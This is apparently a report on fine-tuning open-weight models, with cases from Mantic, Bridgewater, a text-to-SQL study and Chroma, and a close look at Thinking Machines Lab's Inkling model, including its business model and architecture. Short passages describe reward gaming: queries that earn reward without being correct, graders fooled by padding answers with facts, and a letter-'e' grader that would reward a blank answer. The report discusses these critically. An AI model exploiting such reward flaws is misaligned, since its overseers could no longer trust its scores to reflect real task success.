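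A test on past events means little if the model can find out the answers. gpt-oss-120b could not have memorized them in pretraining, because its knowledge ends in June 2024. Search is a bigger worry, because the questions date from spring 2025 and the post from March 2026, so a web search in between could have returned an article reporting the outcome. Mantic does not explain how it restricted its agents to pages from before each question. If later pages were available during training, the model may have learned to look for reported outcomes instead of forecasting. The training questions also span the test period, so one of them could have revealed how an event in the test ended. This leak is probably small, because reinforcement learning conveys so little information per question.

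Research on smaller models makes it more likely that the basic effect is real. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a study led by Lightning Rod Labs, did take measures against leaked outcomes. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 110,000 questions and tested it on 1,265 from the prediction market Polymarket. With seven forecasts averaged per question, the model reached a Brier score of 0.193, statistically level with OpenAI's much larger o1. It was also better calibrated than o1, meaning that events it gave a 70% chance happened closer to 70% of the time. In simulated betting, its forecasts earned $127 and o1's earned $92. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on questions generated from daily news matched gpt-oss-120b, the model that Mantic started from.

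### Financial documents at Bridgewater

Investors at Bridgewater, the world's largest hedge fund, spend much of the day deciding what is worth reading. The fund's research group, AIA Labs, used Tinker to try to automate six of those decisions, including whether a news article matters to a senior investor, whether a central bank document signals where interest rates are going, and where the boilerplate in an email begins. The primary account is Thinking Machines Lab's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (June 2026), which Bridgewater AIA Labs also published on its own site.

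The investors find these decisions easy but have trouble explaining them. For example, they would skip an article about Donald Trump's claim to Greenland and read one about his threat of new tariffs on China, although both mix geopolitics with finance. The researchers measured accuracy as the share of documents on which a model's decision matched the investors'.

Versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT averaged about 50% when the prompt only stated the task. Bridgewater's experts then wrote proper instructions and reframed some of the questions. For news articles, for example, they replaced a yes-or-no question with three labels: relevant and interesting, relevant but uninteresting, and irrelevant. A small company's stock market debut is financial news, but it doesn't interest an investor who follows whole economies. These changes brought the models to the mid-70s, and automatic prompt-optimization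 tools added nothing further. The best general model, which Hedge Fund Alpha's *Bridgewater Teams Up With Ex-OpenAI CEO To Build AI* identifies as OpenAI's GPT 5.5, reached 78.2%. The investors wanted at least 80% before relying on a system.

| Model | Average accuracy on the six tasks |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 44.8% |
| General models, simple prompt | about 50% |
| Qwen3-235B, standard reinforcement learning | 73.5% |
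| Best general model, expert prompt | 78.2% |
| Qwen3-235B, final training recipe | 84.7% |

The researchers started with Qwen3-235B. They first trained models on labels bought from outside vendors, but the results were poor because the labelers were not experts and were often wrong. Asking investors to recheck every label would have cost too much. So the researchers trained a model on the flawed labels, ran it on the same documents and sent the investors only the cases where the model disagreed with the label. The insurer could check its 20,000 closed claims the same way before training on them.

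Even with better labels, standard reinforcement learning got Qwen to only 73.5%. That was almost 29 points above the untrained model but still worse than GPT 5.5 with a good prompt, so prompting would have been the right choice for a firm that stopped there.

The researchers brought the model to 84.7% by making three changes to its training. They filled each batch with examples from a single task and rotated through the six tasks. They switched to the CISPO loss function, which limits how strongly any one token can influence an update. They also added on-policy distillation, with the model's best earlier version as the teacher.

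The researchers then removed each of the three changes in turn. With any two of them, accuracy was between 72.2% and 74.6%, about the same as with none. Either the changes work only when all three are combined, or results vary a good deal between training runs. It is hard to tell which, because the posts report neither repeated runs nor the number of test documents.

The final model made 29.8% fewer mistakes than GPT 5.5 and cost 13.8 times less per task to run. The lower cost comes from its smaller size, so the model's advantage doesn't depend entirely on its 6.5-point lead. The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out that the comparison was internal and that both companies have an interest in the outcome. The published tasks also include only those whose data Bridgewater could release. The group reports a similar pattern on many other internal tasks but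 gives no figures.

### Database queries

Bridgewater was also involved in a study of "text-to-SQL" software, which turns plain-English questions into queries in SQL, the language staff at many firms use to search company databases. In *Putting Task Expertise into RL*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Kimi-K2.6 for this task on Tinker. Most of the team works at the University of Illinois, and Thinking Machines Lab collaborated.

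The team spent much of its effort correcting data from BIRD, a widely used text-to-SQL benchmark that pairs each question with a supposedly correct reference query. In a sample of 2,500 training examples, more than half of the reference queries contained errors. OpenAI's o3 model, which the team used as a first reviewer, caught only about a quarter of the errors that human experts flagged. When the team trained Qwen3-235B on the experts' corrected examples instead of the originals, accuracy rose by 12% to 16% on three tests, two of which the team had not edited.

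Training on corrected data alone brought Kimi-K2.6 to 88.6% on a corrected BIRD test, while GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 scored in the mid-80s. The team then looked for flaws in the reward, which gave a point whenever a query returned the same result as the reference query. In a pilot run, about a third of the rewarded queries were not equivalent to the reference. One averaged the prices of individual items when the question asked about whole orders, and it matched only because every order in that database had a single item. The team used a program that checks whether two queries would also return the same result on other databases, and reduced the reward when they would not.

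Another change addressed cases where the model ignored instructions. One question came with a definition of "sodium-free" as zero sodium, but the model searched for anything below 5. The new reward made the model list each such requirement and check its query against the list.

With both changes, the model answered 91.4% of questions correctly and cost $0.035 per question. When it wrote 16 queries and took the most common result, accuracy rose to 92.97% and the cost to $0.56. Zhu and colleagues put the model's cost at 12% to 15% of that of the two frontier models, but it is unclear whether this figure is for one query or 16, so the more accurate version may not be cheaper than the frontier models.

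The team also describes 92.97% as the first result above the human level of 92.96%. The two scores are tied at best, because the human figure comes from the original BIRD and the model's comes from the corrected test. The lead over the frontier models is more convincing, but the same team corrected both the training examples and the test, so only the fine-tuned model had been trained on the team's way of resolving ambiguous questions. That is useful to a company that wants a model to learn its own conventions, but the scores may exaggerate how much better the model is at SQL in general.

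### A search agent

Fine-tuning can also improve retrieval. In March 2026, Chroma, which makes a database for AI search, released Context-1, a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (Chroma, 2026). Context-1 searches a collection of documents in several steps, discards irrelevant results to save space, and passes a ranked list to a stronger model, which writes the answer.

Chroma generated more than 8,000 practice tasks and began with supervised fine-tuning on searches by larger models such as Kimi K2.5. It then used reinforcement learning with a LoRA adapter. At first the reward counted finding the right documents 16 times as heavily as leaving out wrong ones, because the stronger model can ignore an irrelevant page but cannot use one it never receives. Later in training the ratio fell to 4. Chroma's own tests gave these scores, where 1 is perfect:

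| Model | Web | Finance | Legal | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, untrained | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Context-1, one run | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Context-1, four runs merged | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, same limits | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, larger limit | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The training clearly worked, even on email, which the practice tasks did not include. But a single run of Context-1 did worse than nearly every frontier model in the comparison, and Context-1 matched them only when four runs were merged. The frontier models also had to work within Context-1's limits, with 24,000 tokens of space and repeated prompts to discard results. With 200,000 tokens and no need to discard anything, Claude Opus 4.5 beat even the merged runs on finance and law, and GPT-5.2 improved from 0.65 to 0.80 on finance. Chroma has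 a stronger case on speed and price. It reports that Context-1 runs up to ten times faster than frontier models, and that four runs cost less than one by a larger model.

### Cheaper fixes and newer general models

Every firm in these cases had an alternative to fine-tuning. At Bridgewater, better prompts gained about 25 points without any training, nearly four times the fine-tuned model's final lead. The posts don't describe any test of retrieval, such as adding the most similar labeled documents to each prompt. In the self-distillation study described earlier, retrieval slightly outperformed the best training method for learning facts.

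In forecasting, simple statistical corrections can provide some of the gains sought from fine-tuning. Platt scaling, which needs no access to the weights, fits a curve to a model's past forecasts and uses it to adjust new ones, for example by moving an overconfident model's forecasts closer to 50%. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of analyses from Metaculus and elsewhere, cites one system whose Brier score improved from 0.0999 to 0.0934 this way. Among the winning bots of fall 2025, the practice most closely linked to success was limiting how extreme a forecast could be. Mantic's 7-point gain would be stronger evidence for fine-tuning if the untrained model had received such a correction too. The review also found that professional forecasters still outperformed the bots, so Mantic's success in the Metaculus Cup was not typical.

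A new general model can also make a specialized one obsolete. In the text-to-SQL study, two of the older systems use XiYanSQL-QwenCoder-32B-2412, a model fine-tuned for SQL in late 2024, and add several rounds of drafting and checking. Neither scored above about 83%. By August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 scored higher without any SQL specialization.

On other tasks, general models improved slowly. According to Thinking Machines Lab, GPT 5.4 cost 43% more than GPT 5.2 on Bridgewater's tasks and was only marginally more accurate. In Chroma's tests, GPT-5.4 scored only 0.02 to 0.04 higher than GPT-5.2, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse than Sonnet 4.5. The slow improvement makes sense for Bridgewater, because public text can't teach a model what one firm's investors like to read. SQL is a public skill that AI companies all work on, so a fine-tuned model is more likely to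 lose its lead in it.

Any such lead is relative to the general models available at the time. Bridgewater's 6.5-point lead was over GPT 5.5, and within about two months the text-to-SQL team was comparing its model with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. The lower running cost may last longer than the lead in accuracy, and the corrected labels may stay useful longer than either. Bridgewater can use them to test each new general model and, if that model still falls short, to train a newer open-weight one.

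## The July 2026 launch and the business case

Mantic, Bridgewater and the text-to-SQL team had all fine-tuned other companies' models. On 15 July 2026, Thinking Machines Lab released its own model, Inkling, for customers to train. Since anyone could download it for free, the lab had to give firms a reason to choose it and find a way to earn money when they did.

### What the lab claimed for Inkling

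In its launch post, Thinking Machines Lab conceded that other models were stronger but recommended Inkling as a base for customization because it accepts images and audio as well as text, reasons efficiently and is available on Tinker.

The lab had trained Inkling on a wide range of work, from coding to factual questions, because customers' workflows differ. During training it also varied the software tools Inkling could use and the format for calling them, so that the model would depend less on any particular set. That should help customers, whose software will rarely match the tools used in training.

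Firms pay for the tokens a model uses to think, so efficient reasoning saves them money. Customers can lower Inkling's thinking effort, and the lab reported that on one coding test the model needed a third as many tokens as Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra for the same score. However, Tinker also offers many of Inkling's open-weight rivals, so being on the service doesn't set Inkling apart from them.

The lab had argued more broadly earlier that month, in the essay *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, that most AI is "trained in a handful of places and then frozen", while people gain knowledge and judgment through continuous contact with their work. The home insurer's claims handlers, for example, know which water-damage claims to doubt because they have seen thousands of them. The launch post based its case for fine-tuning on this kind of specialized knowledge. But a fine-tuned model is also frozen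 once its training ends, so the insurer would have to go on collecting decisions and retraining the model for it to keep up with the staff.

This argument for fine-tuning would apply to any good open-weight model. SiliconANGLE's *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access* (2026) and The Next Web's *Thinking Machines debuts Inkling, a giant open model* (2026) both cited Bridgewater's results in support of the lab's strategy, but Bridgewater had trained a Qwen model.

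Inkling had kept improving throughout its reinforcement learning, which suggested to the lab that it would also learn quickly from customers' fine-tuning. The lab's evidence was only indirect, since customers' runs are far smaller and the launch post did not compare a fine-tuned Inkling with a fine-tuned rival. The lab described choosing a base model as partly a matter of feel, and it opened a chat page, the Inkling Playground, where customers could try the model free for a limited time before they paid to train it.

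### Inkling fine-tunes itself

To show what customization means, the lab asked Inkling to fine-tune itself so that it would never use the letter "e". Inkling ran inside OpenCode, a program that lets a model edit files and run commands, and it had access to Tinker. The log that Thinking Machines Lab published shows these steps:

1. Inkling planned the job and wrote 233 lines of code and settings in three files, which covered the goal, the training run and the switch to new weights.
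2. It wrote a grader, a short function that gives an answer 0 if it contains an "e" or "E" and 10 if it doesn't.
3. It generated synthetic training data, using a prompt that asked for long, natural, grammatical answers without the letter. The option to use a separate teacher model was off, so Inkling apparently wrote the examples itself. The pass mark was 10, which suggests that it kept only flawless answers.
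4. It ran supervised fine-tuning on Tinker, going through 32 batches of examples three times, for 96 training steps.
5. After about 27 minutes it reported that the new version had done better than the old one on its test.
6. It handed over the new weights, and a supervising program restarted the assistant with them.

A user then asked what to do when their team releases a large language model. The new version answered in one sentence without the letter "e", suggesting that they "party, thank staff, post a summary", among other things.

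A model can learn from its own answers to do something it can't yet do reliably, as long as it succeeds sometimes. If one attempt in ten avoids the letter, 1,000 attempts give 100 good examples. Training on those makes such answers more likely, even when the prompt no longer includes the instruction.

The demonstration shows that Inkling can carry out a whole training job from a short request, including writing the code. That could matter to the lab's business, because Tinker otherwise requires customers to have someone who can program. Will Knight went further in a launch report, reposted on fast-feed, writing that Inkling had been used to "fine-tune and improve itself".

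It is hard to tell how much Inkling improved, because the lab published only one answer and a log line recording an improvement in the objective. It did not publish how often either version used an "e". The grader also ignores meaning, so a blank answer would earn the full 10 points. The lab did not test whether Inkling had become worse at anything else, although its own work on company documents had shown that narrow training can cause this. A firm that wanted text without "e" could get it without training, because the software that runs a model can block every token containing the letter, though the result might read less well.

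The task was also much easier to set up than most business tasks. A two-line function can check for the letter "e", and Inkling could make its own examples. At Bridgewater, only the investors could say whether an article was worth reading. The insurer would face the same problem with claims that look suspicious only to an experienced handler.

A later demonstration did include a measured result. *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), a Chinese report from 凤凰网, describes how the lab's next model, Inkling 2 Small, fine-tuned the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B to forecast figures such as Wikipedia page views. Inkling 2 Small had a limit of 12 hours and $500. It tried reinforcement learning, returned to supervised fine-tuning when the forecasts became overconfident, and finished in 4 hours 17 minutes for $426. On data kept out of training, the errors were about 15% smaller than those of the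 Qwen model before fine-tuning. A 4-billion-parameter model that hasn't been fine-tuned is easy to beat, but the example gives firms a cost and a result to compare.

### Owning a customized model or renting a stronger one

Axios reported at the launch that demand for open-weight models was growing as companies looked for cheaper AI that they could customize. It cited Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, who had recently complained on CNBC that closed frontier models were too expensive and offered too little clarity about protecting customers' intellectual property. According to The Next Web, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had warned that firms using closed models give away the knowledge in their prompts in addition to paying fees. Neither Karp nor Nadella is a neutral observer, since both sell software to companies that use AI.

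Some buyers may also want a model that isn't Chinese. Ghaffary reported that businesses worried about their AI spending were turning to free Chinese models for some tasks, and that this was raising concerns in the US. According to SiliconANGLE, Mitch Ashley, an analyst at Futurum Group, called Inkling the first Western alternative. That overstates Inkling's novelty, because OpenAI and Nvidia had already released open-weight models.

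How much a firm saves depends on how much it uses the model and on the model's size. Bridgewater's model uses 22 billion parameters for each token and Inkling uses 41 billion, so a firm would probably save less with Inkling than Bridgewater did.

Even a large percentage saving on model costs may not be worth much. The insurer handles 10,000 claims a week, or 520,000 a year. If a closed model costs 2 cents per claim and a customized one costs 0.2 cents, the customized model saves $9,360 a year, which wouldn't pay for the engineer who trained it. If it also sends an extra 5% of claims to the right team, and each misdirected claim costs $20 to sort out, it saves another $520,000 a year. Accuracy therefore matters far more than the price per token at the insurer's scale, though a company that runs a model millions of times a day may care most about price.

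This strengthens the case for renting a strong closed model. At Bridgewater, better prompts brought general models most of the way to the fine-tuned model's accuracy. A firm that relies on prompts can also try a new model in an afternoon and benefit from its provider's next release without training anything. If the insurer fine-tunes Inkling and a better model comes out in the spring, it must either pay for new training or keep the older model.

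Ashley advised choosing the base model carefully, because the cost of switching grows with every customization built on it. The Next Web added that customers who fine-tune Inkling own the result but also bear its safety risk. In return, they decide when their model changes.

Data protection may be the insurer's best reason to want open weights, but the insurer gets the full benefit only if it trains the model in-house instead of on Tinker. It would then need its own cluster of specialized chips and people to run the training, and the lab would earn nothing from that training.

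### How a free model is meant to earn money

According to Ghaffary, Thinking Machines Lab earns its revenue from Tinker and is not trying to make money from Inkling itself. The technology investor Tunguz summed up the plan as "the weights are free, but the customization charges rent". He compared Inkling to Slate Auto's $24,950 electric pickup, which comes without paint or a stereo so that buyers can add what they want. The comparison makes the lab's position look slightly better than it is, because Slate charges for the basic truck, while the lab gives Inkling's weights away.

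SiliconANGLE contrasted this plan with charging for metered access to a model. Tinker is also metered, since customers pay by the token to train and run models on it. In November, Inkling 2 Small cost $1.50 per million training tokens with the shorter of two context lengths, $0.30 per million input tokens and $1 per million output tokens.

At those prices the insurer would be a very small customer. If each of its 20,000 closed claims is 300 tokens long, three passes through them would use 18 million tokens and cost $27. Running the finished model on 10,000 new claims a week would cost about $1, provided it answers without reasoning first. To earn substantial revenue, the lab needs customers that run large reinforcement learning experiments or process enormous amounts of text.

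It also needs those customers to stay on Tinker, but open weights let them leave. Sacra's *Thinking Machines*, an analyst profile of the company, notes that downloaded weights do not by themselves bring in hosting revenue. The lab has to pay for computing and staff even if customers move their models to another provider.

The lab has made such moves easier. At the launch it named Together AI, Fireworks, Modal, Databricks and Baseten as companies that offered Inkling, and said it had worked with partners to help customers deploy models trained on Tinker. It also worked with RadixArk on open-source software for reinforcement learning, so customers can do some of the training elsewhere. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Modal raises $750M at $15.75bn valuation as run rate tops $1bn* that one of these competitors, Modal, had passed $1 billion in annualized revenue, meaning recent sales scaled up to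 a full year.

The lab did not directly address this problem in the launch post, though it temporarily halved Tinker's price for Inkling. Its supporters expect customers to pay for convenience. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, told SiliconANGLE that the business model could be a bigger innovation than Inkling, because the lab charges for the platform that companies will probably want to use for customization. If the approach succeeds, he expects language models to become more of a commodity, which would lower costs for businesses. The platform could also become a commodity, since Fireworks already sells a training service compatible with Tinker.

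Switching costs give the lab limited protection, because an adapter ties the customer to Inkling but not to the lab's servers.

Customers who move to an outside host also take a risk, because the host can drop the model. Doubleword retired Inkling on 30 October 2026, three and a half months after the launch, and recommended Nemotron 3 Ultra as a replacement, according to its *Inkling-NVFP4* page. A customer might then return to Tinker, but might equally switch to Nemotron.

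The lab can keep customers on Tinker by delaying the release of a model's weights. When it announced its next model in *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), it offered access only through Tinker at first and planned to release the weights a week later, after outside safety tests. The lab gave safety as its reason, but the delay also made it the only seller until the weights were released. Axios had noted in July that the open release of Inkling did not mean the lab's later models would be open.

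The lab may also expect returns beyond Tinker fees. It designed Inkling partly to do the background reasoning in its "interaction models", a system for working with AI through live voice and video. If that system becomes a successful product, the lab could recover some of Inkling's cost even if many customers fine-tune elsewhere.

### Revenue and valuation

Thinking Machines Lab is private and does not have to publish its accounts, and the available figures come mostly from unnamed sources. In September 2026, PYMNTS's *Thinking Machines Lab Seeks $1 Billion at $40 Billion Valuation* relayed a report by The Information that the company had at least a few hundred million dollars in annualized revenue. This figure is a poor measure of demand for Inkling, because the model had been out for only seven weeks and the company had been selling training on other companies' models through Tinker for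 much longer.

Bloomberg's *Murati's Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) put Thinking Machines at $10 billion before its first investment, or $12 billion including the $2 billion raised. In November 2025, Bloomberg reported early talks at a valuation of $50 billion to $60 billion, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Thinking Machines Aims to Quadruple Valuation to $60 Billion*. By the time Inkling launched, The Next Web described a funding round at $50 billion as stalled.

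New talks followed in September. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported a valuation of at least $40 billion before the investment, with Accel, an existing shareholder, negotiating to lead. Early versions of the story mentioned at least $1 billion of new money, and many outlets repeated that figure. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*, explained that The Information had since increased it to between $5 billion and $6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia. The details came from Andreessen Horowitz, which had described the talks to its own investors and, as a shareholder, benefits from a high valuation.

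On 6 November, 凤凰网 relayed a Business Insider report that the company was in talks to raise $5 billion at a $40 billion pre-money valuation, in a round again led by Accel. Стаценко, in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*, gave the same figures and added that a third of the team had left. Sacra's profile, which covers the November model, still lists a $12 billion valuation and $2 billion in total funding, so the round had probably not closed when Sacra updated it.

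A $40 billion valuation would be hard to justify by Tinker's current business. If annualized revenue is $300 million, that valuation would be about 133 times revenue, while Modal's $15.75 billion valuation is less than 16 times its revenue. Investors in Thinking Machines Lab must be expecting much faster growth, or paying for models and products that don't exist yet. According to PYMNTS, the company would use the new money to train models, rent computing power and hire.

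Nvidia's investment is weaker evidence of the lab's value, because Nvidia also sells the lab chips and would probably get some of the money back as orders. The lab faces large bills for the Nvidia systems it agreed to install and for a reported Google Cloud deal, which Axios described as worth several billion dollars.

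## Inkling as a starting point for adaptation

Tinker's customers can choose among more than 20 models, so Thinking Machines Lab has to persuade them that Inkling is worth training. A few parts of the model's design give customers a direct reason to train it. Others mainly make it cheaper to run, and the effect of some is unknown because the lab published no tests of them.

### Size and routing

Inkling uses only 41 billion of its 975 billion parameters for each token, which reduces the computation needed for training and use, while the larger total lets it store more knowledge. Raschka, a machine-learning engineer and author who read Inkling's configuration file, compared it with two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters (40 billion active), and Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion (32 billion active). Inkling therefore needs about as much computation per token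 as GLM-5.2 and more than Kimi K2.5.

A comparison with the lab's own Inkling-Small, which has 276 billion parameters, suggests that Inkling's extra size helps it recall facts. In July the two models scored less than a point apart on hard exam questions and on fixing software bugs. But on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, Inkling got 43.9% right and the preview of Inkling-Small got 20.9%. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, found a smaller gap on its own knowledge test, with 40% for Inkling and 31% for Inkling-Small. The home insurer from the earlier examples would benefit little from this because it looks up its policy terms, but a firm whose task draws on thousands of products or drugs might benefit more.

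Inkling has 66 layers, and all but the first two contain experts. In each of those 64 layers, the router scores the 256 experts to choose 6, then uses the scores to weight their outputs and those of the 2 shared experts. To stop the router from sending everything to the same few experts during training, the lab added a bias that makes underused experts more likely to be chosen.

In the lab's LoRA study, adapters worked best on the layers that hold most of the weights, which in Inkling are the experts. An adapter on one expert learns only from the tokens the router sends there. If the router spread tokens evenly, each expert would receive 6/256, or 2.3%, of them. The insurer's 20,000 claims come to about 6 million tokens, so each expert would process about 140,000 tokens per pass.

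Real claims resemble one another, so the router would probably send far more tokens to some experts than to others. Adapters on experts that rarely process claims would then hardly change, which may help preserve the abilities those experts support. The lab did not publish a test of this at launch.

### Attention, position and short convolutions

In an attention layer, each token draws information from the tokens before it. In 55 of Inkling's layers a token can reach back only 512 tokens, and in the other 11 it can reach the whole text. The two kinds alternate in a 5:1 pattern. For a document of 100,000 tokens, attention in every layer to the whole text would take about 330 billion comparisons between pairs of tokens:

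- 66 full layers: 66 × 100,000² / 2 ≈ 330 billion
- Inkling's mix: 11 × 100,000² / 2 + 55 × 100,000 × 512 ≈ 58 billion

Inkling therefore makes about 18% as many comparisons, so it is cheaper to train on long files. The downloaded model accepts up to a million tokens, but Tinker offered Inkling with limits of 64,000 and 256,000. The 256,000-token limit is enough for nearly 400 pages, which is longer than almost any home insurance claim.

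Attention by itself ignores word order, so a model needs some way to represent position. Most current models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each token's vector by an angle that depends on where the token stands. Inkling instead adds a learned term to the attention score:

score = similarity of the two tokens + bias for their distance

The bias also depends on the content of the tokens, so the model can learn to give the most weight to immediate neighbors for some words. The lab found that this worked better than RoPE and extrapolated better to longer texts, but it gave no figures at the launch. If the better extrapolation persists after fine-tuning, a firm could save money by training on short files and then run the model on long ones.

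Raschka noticed in the configuration that, in the layers that attend to the whole text, the position bias covers only the last 1,024 tokens. The model can still use earlier tokens, but it gets no direct signal of how far back they are. An insurer whose decisions depend on the order of events in a long file should probably date every entry.

Each layer also contains four short convolutions, which mix a token's representation with those of the three tokens before it. According to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026), they are meant to handle simple local patterns so that attention and the experts don't have to. Raschka pointed out that the lab published no ablation, a test in which developers remove one part and measure what changes. Without one, nobody outside the lab can tell whether the convolutions improve quality, stabilize training or do very little.

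Training software has to support these unusual parts, so a firm that trains in-house has fewer tools to choose from. This doesn't affect Tinker customers, because the lab runs the software for them. Hugging Face suggested that users of its reinforcement learning library leave Inkling unchanged and use it as the teacher for a smaller model. Its proposed method, GOLD, can match up the probabilities of two models even when they split text into different tokens. Firms could use it to transfer some of Inkling's skill at reading documents to a model small enough to run on a phone.

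Inkling also comes with extra layers that predict several tokens ahead. The main model checks these predictions and keeps the ones that match its own, which speeds up generation without changing the output. If a firm fine-tunes the main model but not these layers, their predictions will match less often, and the firm will probably lose part of the speed-up.

### Images and audio without separate encoders

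Inkling has only a small embedding layer for each kind of input, whereas many models that accept pictures first pass them through an encoder, a separate network that turns an image into a summary the language model can use. Inkling's software cuts an image into patches of 40 × 40 pixels, so a photo of 1,000 × 800 pixels becomes 500 patches. It cuts sound into chunks of a tenth of a second, so a five-minute phone call becomes 3,000 chunks, and records how strong each band of pitch is in each chunk. The same 66 layers then process patches, chunks and text together.

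This design should help with adaptation because an adapter on those layers can change how the model interprets a photo or a voice as well as how it writes. With a separate encoder, a customer who trains only the language model cannot train it to use details that the encoder has discarded. The lab trained Inkling's image and audio parts on general data, so an insurer that wanted the model to distinguish a split hose from a corroded joint would still have to supply labeled photos.

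Inkling differs most from other open models in audio. On Audio MC, a test of spoken conversation, Thinking Machines Lab reported 56.6% for Inkling, 24.3% for the open-weight Qwen3-Omni and 66.8% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The lab published three audio training recipes with the model. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) recommends keeping recordings under 20 minutes, a limit that most calls to a claims line would meet.

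On two image benchmarks, Inkling scored below Kimi K2.6, which customers can also train on Tinker. Kimi K2.6 scored 80.4% to Inkling's 78.1% on questions about scientific charts, and 79.0% to 73.5% on MMMU Pro, a set of college-level problems with pictures. A firm that works with photos and documents but no sound therefore has little reason to prefer Inkling for its handling of these inputs. Hugging Face expects Inkling's ability to take in video frames to be useful for fine-tuning, but had not tested how well the model understands video without fine-tuning.

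### How the lab trained thinking effort

Customers can set how long Inkling reasons before it answers. To train this, the lab specified an effort level in the system message, the hidden instruction at the start of a conversation, and subtracted a penalty from the reinforcement learning reward for every token. The penalty was larger at lower effort levels.

The numbers in this example are invented. A correct answer earns 1 point. The model can reason for 2,000 tokens and be right 70% of the time, or for 10,000 tokens and be right 85% of the time.

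| Cost per 1,000 tokens | Average reward, short reasoning | Average reward, long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (low effort) | 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60 | 0.85 − 0.50 = 0.35 |
| 0.005 (high effort) | 0.70 − 0.01 = 0.69 | 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80 |

Short reasoning gets more reward in the first row, while long reasoning gets more in the second. Over millions of attempts, the model learned to adjust the length of its reasoning to the message.

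The lab then measured Inkling at settings from 0.2 to 0.99 on three benchmarks. One was Terminal Bench 2.1, in which a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer. The claim that Inkling matches Nemotron 3 Ultra with a third of the tokens is based on this test. The comparison favors Inkling somewhat, because the lab tried many settings for its own model and showed each rival only at its default. Raschka also noted that a fair comparison of speed would need the same hardware and serving setup for both models.

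Independent tests support the broader claim. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026) reports an average of 25,000 output tokens per task for Inkling, compared with 43,000 for GLM-5.2, 38,000 for Kimi K2.6 and 37,000 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. In later tests by Artificial Analysis, lowering Inkling's effort setting from "xhigh" to "high" reduced its token use from 80.3 million to 38.3 million and its time per task from 9 minutes to 3.8, while its score fell only from 12 to 11.

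Hugging Face tried a handful of questions and found that medium effort was usually enough. The exception was a question about an infographic, which Inkling answered incorrectly at medium effort, using 1,378 tokens, and correctly at high effort, using 3,859. On the audio questions, more effort improved the model's reasoning about the audio but not its ability to recognize what was in it.

Customers who use reinforcement learning can copy the lab's method by subtracting a small penalty per token from their reward. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) could damage the effort control, though. If every training example has a similarly short answer and no reasoning, the model may learn to answer that way at any effort setting, much as ordinary SFT shortened Olmo's reasoning in the self-distillation study. A firm should test its fine-tuned model at several settings before relying on them.

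Inkling's reasoning also became terser during training, although the reward did not directly encourage this. Early in training, the model began a physics problem with "We need to understand"; later, it began with "We need determine". The lab considers the later style comprehensible and found no effect on the final answers, but staff who review why the model rejected a claim will find the terser reasoning harder to read.

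### Unfamiliar tools and calibrated answers

The lab varied the software tools and their formats during Inkling's training, so a customer should need fewer examples to teach the model to use an in-house system. On MCP Atlas, a test of tasks that need several tools, Inkling scored 74.1%, compared with 44.7% for Nemotron 3 Ultra and 77.8% for GLM-5.2. But the lab didn't compare Inkling with a version trained on fixed tools, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

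The lab also trained Inkling for calibration, so that its stated confidence would match how often it is right. Part of this training used forecasting questions with known outcomes and proper scoring rules, the same approach as Mantic's. Another part used short factual questions and a reward that made guessing unattractive. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses w points and "I don't know" earns nothing. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − w(1 − p) on average. That is positive only when

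p > w / (1 + w)

With w = 1 the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with w = 3 when it is more than 75% sure. The lab required a guess in some prompts and discouraged one in others, to teach the model to follow the user's preference.

For longer answers, the lab used two automated graders. The first checked each answer against a list of points it should contain. A model can raise its score on such a check by adding many plausible facts, since some may match the list, so the second grader searched the web for each claim and subtracted points for those that were wrong. A firm could grade its own reports the same way, with the second grader searching the firm's files instead of the web.

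Inkling's results on Artificial Analysis's knowledge test in July were modest. It answered 40% of questions correctly and about 38% incorrectly, and declined to answer the other 22% or so. The test subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, so Inkling scored about 2, compared with 4 for GLM-5.2, 6 for Kimi K2.6 and 40 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

Calibration would be very useful to the insurer, which could let the model route claims when its confidence is high and send the others to a handler. But fine-tuning can make calibration worse. A reward of 1 for the right team and 0 for the wrong one gives the model no incentive for expressing uncertainty. An insurer that wants usable probabilities should have the model output them during training, score them with a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, and check them on claims kept out of the training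 set.

### The data from Kimi K2.5

Some firms have rules about where their software comes from, and may be concerned that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, generated some of the examples for Inkling's first round of supervised fine-tuning. The lab pretrained Inkling from scratch, so it contains none of Kimi's weights.

Companies that build on Chinese models already face questions from customers and the press. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the coding company Cursor drew criticism in March for building its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5. Financial firms have hesitated because they worry that inherited censorship could distort, for example, a model's account of risk in the Chinese property market.

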